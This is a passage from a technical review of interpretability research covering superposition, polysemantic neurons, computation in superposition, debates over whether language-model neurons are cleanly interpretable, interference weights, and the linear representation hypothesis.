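Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a better definition in two clauses. A set of features is in superposition if

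1. each feature's direction has a non-zero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. some decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

This rules out W = [1, 0], but it admits two features whose directions lie 60° apart in a plane, even though there are as many dimensions as features and a linear map recovers both exactly. Shi and colleagues account for the number of dimensions with a "packing degree", which is the size of the largest set of features that satisfies both clauses, divided by m. A value above one means the layer holds more readable features than dimensions.

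| Case | WᵀW not invertible | Two clauses | Packing degree above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature stored, one dropped | Yes | No | No |
| Two rare features, opposite directions, one dimension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but both features almost always active | Yes | No | No |
| Two features 60° apart in two dimensions | No | Yes | No |
| Two perpendicular features, rotated away from the neurons | No | No | No |

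The last column gives the answer most researchers would want, but it requires a choice of decoder. For example, a thousand on/off features, exactly one of which is active at a time, can be stored in one dimension with W = [1, 2, 3, …, 1000]. Then h is the number of the active feature, and a decoder that may use any function recovers all thousand. A linear map followed by ReLU can recover only the first and the last. This second decoder is the more sensible standard, because the next layer of a network also has to work with something like a linear map and a non-linearity. Fully specifying a claim of superposition therefore requires a list of features, a distribution for them, a type of decoder and a tolerance.

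Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help a network, and none of these definitions requires it to be harmful. They trained a network like the toy model to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Unlike the original toy features, real words occur together in patterns. The network gave related words similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". The names of the months formed a circle, as they do in some language models. This clustering was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights.

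### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, and each feature is a direction, then at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic for at least three other reasons.

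A neuron can respond to several features because the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. If two features each align with their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The features still don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation recovers both exactly. Such mixing can arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to one neuron, and regularization or noise in training preserved the arrangement.

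Alternatively, the network might not represent the features as directions. For example, a neuron might signal a cat with values between 0 and 1 and a car with values between 1 and 2. It would respond to both, but counting directions would be the wrong way to describe it.

The network may also have no features in any useful sense. If it has memorized the labels of a large set of random inputs, it may work like a lookup table in which each neuron is active for an arbitrary collection of entries. The simplest description of what a neuron responds to would then be a list of those entries.

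A rotation solves the first case but not superposition. Methods that look for a small number of underlying variables, as much earlier work on "disentangled" representations did, may therefore work on polysemantic neurons but fail when features outnumber dimensions. Bereska and Gavves adopt superposition as their working hypothesis, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

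### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. Real layers also have to compute new features from old ones, and the storage results don't show that a network can do this while the features share dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. A network can compute |x| with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. When the features were often active, each neuron was used for one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons were used for several, until all of them were. Sharing neurons let the networks handle more features, but with some error.

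Hänni and colleagues developed a general theory in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). Their main task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of n on/off features, which is on only when both features are on. Their network connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron activates only if at least two of its inputs are on. To check whether features 3 and 8 are both on, one averages the neurons connected to both. Other pairs sometimes activate some of these neurons, but the average is still close to the right answer if few features are on at once.

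When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons this requires grows roughly as √n, while the number of pairs grows as n²/2. However, this result concerns very large n. If each input has its own neuron, the bound grows as the eighth power of log n, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any list of q pairwise ANDs, in any order, with only its weights changing. There are q! orders, so the weights must hold about q log q bits of information. A fixed number of layers with N neurons each has on the order of N² weights, and if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N must be at least about √(q log q). Equivalently, N neurons can compute at most on the order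 of N²/log N features, whereas a layer of the same width can store exponentially many if few are active at once. The limit applies to an architecture that must handle every such list. A network built for one particular function may need fewer neurons, so the limit does not contradict the √n construction, which always computes the same ANDs.

Whether training finds such solutions is a separate question. Braun and colleagues (2025) appeared to have an example, a network with 50 neurons that computed the ReLU of 100 rare features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a connection that carried the input past the neurons. This connection unintentionally mixed a little of every feature into the target for every other, so the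 task became to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that had already learned the original solution. This result removes the reason for thinking that the network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, although Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully explained how the network used the mixing, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

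Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), whose experiments Shi and colleagues also describe, then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again served only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it served all 100 about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the result depends heavily on the loss, and language models train on a different loss from either of these.

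### Whether the claim is precise in a language model

A critic can put the case against the term in five steps.

1. A layer is in superposition if it holds more readable features than dimensions.
2. To establish this, someone has to count the features.
3. In a toy model the experimenter chooses n, so the count is known.
4. In a language model nobody has a way to count features that is independent of the method for finding them.
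5. The claim is therefore precise about toy models and not yet precise about language models.

The fourth step is hard to deny. Elhage and colleagues concede that ordinary models come with no ground truth about their features, and Prieto and colleagues built their word experiment for that reason. A more basic problem is that the same activations can fit several lists of features, as with "weekday" and "Monday", and the choice of list can decide whether there is any superposition. Suppose a network sees one shape at a time, which can be any of four shapes in any of four colours. It uses two neurons for the shape and two for the colour, and each neuron takes the value +1 or −1. If the features are the 16 combinations, such as "red triangle", the network stores four features per dimension. If they are the four shapes and the four colours, it stores two. If each neuron's value is a feature, there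 are four perpendicular features in four dimensions and no superposition.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because showing that a layer holds more than m features doesn't require a complete count. A list of m + 1 properties is enough, if someone specifies them in advance and shows that their directions overlap and that a single decoder recovers them all. For example, GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and gives each a vector of 768 numbers, from which a decoder can recover the token. If tokens are the features, this layer has about 65 features per dimension. This case is easy because only one token is present at each position, but the claim is as precise as any in the toy model. The criticism therefore applies to general claims that a model's features are in superposition, when nobody has specified those features.

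Defenders can also reply that scientists often accept a hypothesis about things they can't count directly if its predictions turn out right. The best example is work by Liu and colleagues (2025) on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. The average squared cosine similarity between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m. If a model's loss comes mainly from interference between such directions, it should also fall as 1/m, so doubling the model's width should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with strong superposition. They then examined open language models, treating tokens as the features, and found that the loss due to limited width fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

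The measured exponent is close to the predicted −1, although the difference is larger than the stated error. The prediction came from a theory of superposition rather than a curve fitted afterwards. But the toy model gives other exponents when common features are much more frequent than rare ones, so the prediction applies to language only if its feature frequencies are not too uneven. Liu and colleagues measured token frequencies and found that they met this condition. They examined only the final part of the model, which turns activations into predictions of the next token, and other mechanisms might produce a similar exponent. A stronger test would change the amount of interference while holding the width fixed, and check whether the loss changes as the theory predicts.

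Predictions that need a count of the model's own features are harder to test. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, because many slight overlaps can add up. In their toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe two attempts to check the link in larger networks, where no such count was available and both studies used SAEs as a substitute. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstructed more robust image classifiers more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues estimated the effective number of active latents, and found that it could rise as networks became more robust. The two studies measured different quantities, so their results may not conflict, and they don't show, separately or together,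 whether the prediction is right.

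## Whether trained networks use superposition

Toy models show that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but not whether networks trained on real images and text do so. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that they do. A few striking neurons and circuits convinced most researchers. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped discover the most important of these examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. Several groups have since published experiments on the same question.

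### The evidence that convinced the field

Both classic examples come from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. One is the neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The other is the circuit, described in *Zoom In*, that spreads a car signal over dog neurons. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a kind of storage from which later layers recover the car signal. That is a third-level claim because it assigns the spread signal a function.

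Two studies from 2023 seemed to show that neurons in language models were just as tangled. Bricken and colleagues, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

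Both figures belong to the first level, since they concern what activates a neuron and not what it does. A low score may mean that a neuron responds to unrelated things, or only that the rater or the labelling tool was poor. A neuron may also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition.

### The case for a misreading

Cammarata objects to the car circuit because no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons. He now regards the pattern as ordinary generalization and composition. The car circuit is the only one of its kind he has seen, and he knows of no other published example.

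By definition, superposition requires both overlapping directions and a decoder that can recover each feature. In a trained network, the later layers have to be that decoder, so if he is right about them, the circuit does not meet the definition. Other examples of superposition could still exist, even if this one, the best known, is ruled out.

According to MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, Cammarata also has a new explanation for the cat and car neuron: he thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in other objects, and later layers should use it as a clue to shape.

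Cammarata has another explanation for the unreadable late layers of InceptionV1. He blames the architecture, along with weak tools that made the layers look worse than they were. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, whereas almost none were when he first studied it. This is again first-level evidence, and it is about a new network. It shows that a network of this size doesn't need unreadable neurons, but not that the original had none. To address the original, Cammarata also retrained the old architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they had expanded to cover related subjects rather than arbitrary mixtures.

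In a more telling experiment, Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the toy model, a network with too few dimensions for its features packs rare, unrelated ones together. In Cammarata's small networks, by contrast, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. In the toy model's terms, the small networks dropped distinctions instead of storing them with interference.

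However, inspecting neurons one at a time would miss distinctions that a network stores across several neurons, and there is evidence that InceptionV1 contains some. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the network's early layers uncovered curve detectors that were not apparent in any individual neuron and that filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also separated some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

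*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports experiments on AlexNet, an older image classifier, that favoured principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) over neurons. This result counts against neurons as the units of analysis, but it isn't evidence for superposition, because a layer never has more principal components than dimensions.

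### What "90% have one main job" means

Figures across the AI industry praised Cammarata's essay, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. The essay's estimates for language models are about neuron "poles". In many current models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the MLP block computes from the stream h:

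a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
- about 7% have two related jobs, and
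- 2–4% are not yet understood.

He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units makes a network appear to have less superposition. The smallest toy example of superposition stores two features in one dimension by giving them opposite signs. A neuron that used positive values for cats and negative values for tax law would do the same, but this method would count it as two units with one feature each. The estimate is therefore compatible with up to two unrelated features per neuron.

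The word "related" raises a bigger problem. Cammarata attributes most remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training that branch off from earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The history makes the final combination intelligible, but a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a rater who knows that a neuron's patterns are supposed to be related will usually find a link. As a control, raters could judge whether pairs of passages are related without knowing whether each pair activated the same neuron or two different ones. The useful number would be the difference between the rates at which they judged the two kinds of pair to be related.

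Cammarata acknowledges that the figures are uncertain. They depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. At weak activations, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic also responds to steam engines. In the small samples he has examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He would not put much weight on any single score, and he calls the essay a "working hypothesis". He works for Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability products and would benefit if networks turned out to be readable.

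The estimate stays at the first level, and the contrast with 2023 is hard to interpret because the models, the tools and the scoring rules have all changed.

### How few neurons a prediction needs

Other researchers have intervened on neurons, which can take a claim to the second level. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, choose the right form of a verb. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributed to this preference. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

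About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference. When the researchers instead set those 200 to their average values and left the rest unchanged, the preference almost disappeared.

SAE latents did no better than neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they wrongly treated the entries of the MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block, just after the non-linearity. The non-linearity acts on each activation separately, which favours individually meaningful activations during training. The block's output has no such preferred axes, and circuits built from its entries had to be about 100 times as large as those built from the activations. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

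This is solid second-level evidence about four kinds of template sentence. The same researchers also studied questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as mapping the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons, which begins to support a third-level claim.

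*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In every layer, the experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

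That result is also evidence at the second level, since it shows that weak activations matter little on average. But a small average effect can include a large effect on a few tokens. If the loss is normally 2 per token, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. The average would rise by the same amount if the loss rose by 5.8 on 1% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest, which could mean that the network had lost some rare skill.

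inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, these pseudonymous researchers fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and found how many neurons they had to keep. In dense models, where every neuron runs on every token, the share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. The number rose all the same, because large models have so many more neurons.

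| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These are also second-level results. They don't conflict with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "is" and "are" is a small part of a prediction, while the loss depends on the probability of every possible next token.

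The 23-model study also qualifies the 92.2% figure. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that runs on every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons if the shared expert is counted. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

Mixture-of-experts models may also look cleaner because an expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them. A neuron can then seem selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

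### Why sparse use does not refute superposition

A network can use superposition even if most of its neurons are idle on any given token. Superposition works best when features are rare, and a network that activates few neurons at a time can still have every neuron respond to dozens of unrelated features.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and represents 100,000 features, each by turning on its own random set of five neurons. That makes 500,000 assignments, so each neuron serves 50 unrelated features on average. If 100 features are present at a time, at most 500 neurons are on, and zeroing the rest, at least 95% of the layer, would change nothing.

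The next layer can still read the features. To check for one, it adds up the activations of that feature's five neurons, subtracts 4 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if all five are on and 0 otherwise. An absent feature causes a false alarm only if other features happen to have switched on all five of its neurons, and the chance of that is about

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

With 100,000 features to check, this comes to roughly one false alarm every 30 inputs. The layer therefore holds ten readable features per neuron with little error. It would pass the ablation test that Tigges and colleagues used, and more easily than any of the real models did.

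Small circuits don't refute superposition either. In the imaginary layer, a task that depended on 40 features would have a circuit of at most 200 neurons, but each neuron would also help represent 49 other features. A researcher can detect this only by examining the same neurons on other tasks.

The rising counts in the 23-model study don't establish superposition either. A large model may use more neurons per token simply because it applies more knowledge to each prediction.

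### What a neuron adds to the stream

A better test is whether the jobs that share a neuron are really different. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined this through neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. An active neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to see which words that vector favours. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the J-lens works by nudging the stream at one layer, recording how the final layer responds on average over many texts, and converting that response into a score for each token.

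Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs make it look polysemantic. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This evidence bears on superposition much more directly than sparsity does. If a neuron represented both cats and tax law, its output vector would presumably favour words for both, and such vectors appear to be rare. But the J-lens can show only content that affects the choice of words, and because we apply it to one neuron's vector at a time, it would miss a feature that exists only in the sum of several vectors.

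The percentage is a first-level result about what the vectors contain. Interventions provide some second-level support for reading neurons by their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neuron vectors selected this way steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Tigges and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons had caused them and how later neurons used them, and called each group a mode. This comes close to the right test for whether two things are one concept, because it depends on how the network itself uses the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

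They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways.

1. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is first-level evidence, and the comparison is easy. Even a vague label such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from a random mixture of recipes and computer code. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.
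2. The second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token in the range where it is strongly active. When the researchers put the predicted values into the network in place of the real ones, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage that ablating the neuron had caused. This reaches the second level and supports part of a third-level claim, because the description has to supply particular values that the rest of the network can use.
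3. Given the description, a model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Here the description made a successful prediction about new text, which is a small step towards the fourth level.

Together, these results make it unlikely that most neurons in this model are like those in the imaginary layer, where a short description would cover only one job in fifty. They provide less evidence about weak activations, which the descriptions and modes largely leave out.

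### Superposition in the residual stream

Most of this evidence concerns the neurons inside MLP blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that a typical well-trained transformer has something like superposition in its residual stream and none in its neurons. She offers four reasons:

- superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference;
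- the stream has a much greater need for compression;
- correcting the errors would probably cost more than it was worth; and
- when Goodfire researchers split a language model's weights into simpler components, they found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

Only the last of the four reasons is based on a measurement, and that measurement depends on the method's rule for what counts as one component.

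Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to one another. The more neurons there are with distinct functions and distinct output vectors, the more those vectors must overlap. Neurons that each have one clear function therefore support the case for superposition in the stream, provided that later layers can recover their separate contributions. The case would be weaker if many neurons had nearly the same output vector.

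New evidence also suggests that the stored representations break down into stable features. One objection to SAEs has been that their latents change with the SAE's size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports tests of SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. Many latents in the small SAEs reappeared in all the larger ones, and sufficiently large SAEs contained both general features and their more specific versions. If most latents in the largest SAEs are equally stable, the embedding models represent far more features than they have dimensions. These results are first-level evidence because they concern what the representations contain, not how a model uses that content.

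Facts are the hardest case for the view that neurons are free of superposition, because language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed how an MLP block can store more facts than it has neurons. They treated a fact as a link from one vector to another, such as from "France" to "Paris", and constructed weights that store F facts using a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. A block with m neurons and a stream of width d has a number of parameters proportional to md, so it can store on the order of d/log F facts per neuron, which is far more than one in a wide model.

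In this construction, the weights that determine when a neuron is active are random, so no neuron has an identifiable role. Trained models seem to work differently. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Whether this is superposition depends on the choice of features, as with the coloured shapes. If every fact is a feature, the block holds more features than it has neurons, and the features overlap. If the features are concepts such as "France" and "capital city", the model combines a modest number of them in many ways.

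### Whether clean neurons make a network readable

MIT Technology Review also collected sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand.

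The charge that the essay was a hunch was stronger in October, before the November experiments. Potts's other point still stands, partly because superposition in the stream gives nearly every neuron some direct connection to nearly every later one, whether or not that connection does anything useful. The strength of the connection, which researchers call a virtual weight, is r·w, where w is the vector that the earlier neuron adds to the stream and r is the list of weights with which the later neuron reads it. Even two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in size, so r·w is rarely zero.

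Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define an interference weight as a connection between two interpretable parts, through the residual stream, that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such weights would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features, because the features would still have to pass through a stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. Two parts that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which someone reading the weights would mistake for part of the mechanism.

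Anthropic researchers had noticed many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose two ends were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer small enough to study weight by weight. They divided it into virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and scored each weight for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the output, and helpfulness is whether and how much the weight improves the model's predictions.

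Scores of this kind belong to the second level. They could also be better evidence of superposition than a polysemantic neuron. Training should remove a weight that makes predictions worse, unless removing it would damage other weights that share the same dimensions. But the researchers assume from the start that models use superposition. Incomplete training could leave harmful weights behind, and a weight that is useless on ordinary text may matter on a rare input.

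Rare inputs are also where a safety researcher would most want an explanation to hold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire which texts its results were based on, and proposed tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. The average loss on ordinary text and the 95% score against random passages cannot support a fourth-level claim, but the neuron descriptions would support one if they predicted what a model does with these inputs.

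## Whether concepts are directions in activation space

Researchers who describe the residual stream as being in superposition assume that each feature has a direction in it. Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering vectors all rely on much the same assumption, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025, and found that its meaning varies among them.

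### Two tenets

Elhage and colleagues originally called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that this definition conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second much more important and summed it up in two tenets.

1. **Composition as addition.** A network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. The activation for feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style.
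2. **Intensity as scaling.** The length of a feature's vector represents how intense the feature is, or how confident the network is that it is present. An ambiguous reference to Monday adds a shorter Monday vector.

Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for questions such as how to think about weights.

The two tenets do not guarantee that a linear probe can read a feature. The smallest toy example of superposition satisfies both exactly, yet linear decoders recover its features poorly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate parts of the hypothesis.

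### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a formal version. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in that respect only, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender, and distinguish three senses in which it can be linear:

- **Subspace:** the differences between the two words' vectors point the same way for every pair.
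- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

Let λ be the model's final activation for a text, and γ(y) the vector it uses to score the word y as the next word. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If gender is linear in the subspace sense, the difference on the right is a positive multiple of the same vector g for every pair. Then g also works as a probe, so gender is linear in the measurement sense too.

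The vector that changes gender usually differs from g, the vector that measures it. Adding v to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so v needs a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the vector of every concept that should stay fixed. Suppose g = (1, 0) and the vector for capitalization is (1, 1). Adding g raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 without changing capitalization.

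Park and colleagues connect g and v by changing the inner product, the rule that determines which vectors count as perpendicular. The ordinary inner product is arbitrary here, because multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A changes the angles between concept vectors without changing the model's predictions. They instead look for an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, and they estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors. This inner product converts the probe g into the steering vector v by the formula v = Cov(γ)⁻¹g.

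*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. With the prompt "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and, at the highest strength, pushed "king" out of the top five.

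These theorems cover only the last layer, where the model's design makes the scores linear. Researchers mostly probe and steer the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues report that linear structure is usually clearest, for reasons nobody has established. The perpendicular concepts are also weak evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern practically everywhere, even where it should not appear.

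### The weak form, the strong form and the evidence

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, writing as lsgos, 2024) separates a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. One counterexample would refute the strong form, but Lee and colleagues point out that nothing can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some".

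The first evidence for the subspace sense came from word vectors, where "king" − "man" + "woman" gives a vector near "queen". How often this arithmetic works depends on the benchmark. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies on one benchmark and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

Linear probes support the measurement sense. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, cites probes that recover places and dates from language models, and others that separate true statements from false ones across many topics. A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the information linearly in terms the researchers haven't tried. For example, when Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer trained on the board game Othello for black and white pieces, accuracy was only 62–75%. When they probed instead for which pieces belonged to the player about to move,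 it reached 99%.

Steering supports the intervention sense. When Anthropic researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers focused on the bridge. But a vector can produce a behaviour without matching the model's representation of it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla checked whether steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT break down into the SAE latents for the same concepts. The right latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This low rate may be partly due to the SAE, whose latents are an imperfect list of the model's concepts.

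We also have reason to expect linearity in some places more than others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proved that learning to predict the next token produces linear concepts in a simplified model of language. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues found relations such as country to capital to be linear when the two words often occur together in the training data, but not rarer pairings such as company to chief executive.

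### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two features that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together. They clustered SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same for the months.

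They then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. This is good second-level evidence that the models use the circle, although GPT-2 also has a circle and answered only 8 questions correctly.

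If the days of the week lie on a circle, moving forward one day is a rotation, and adding the same vector to every day can't reproduce it. Suppose the days are evenly spaced with Monday at 0°, which puts Thursday at 154° and Friday at 206°. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday onto Thursday's position gives a point at about 136°, which is further from Friday than Thursday is.

The circle is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but it does not contradict Olah's tenets. Each day still has its own direction, and a model could add the day to other features and scale it. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call the circle non-linear only in the sense that it does not fit on a line.

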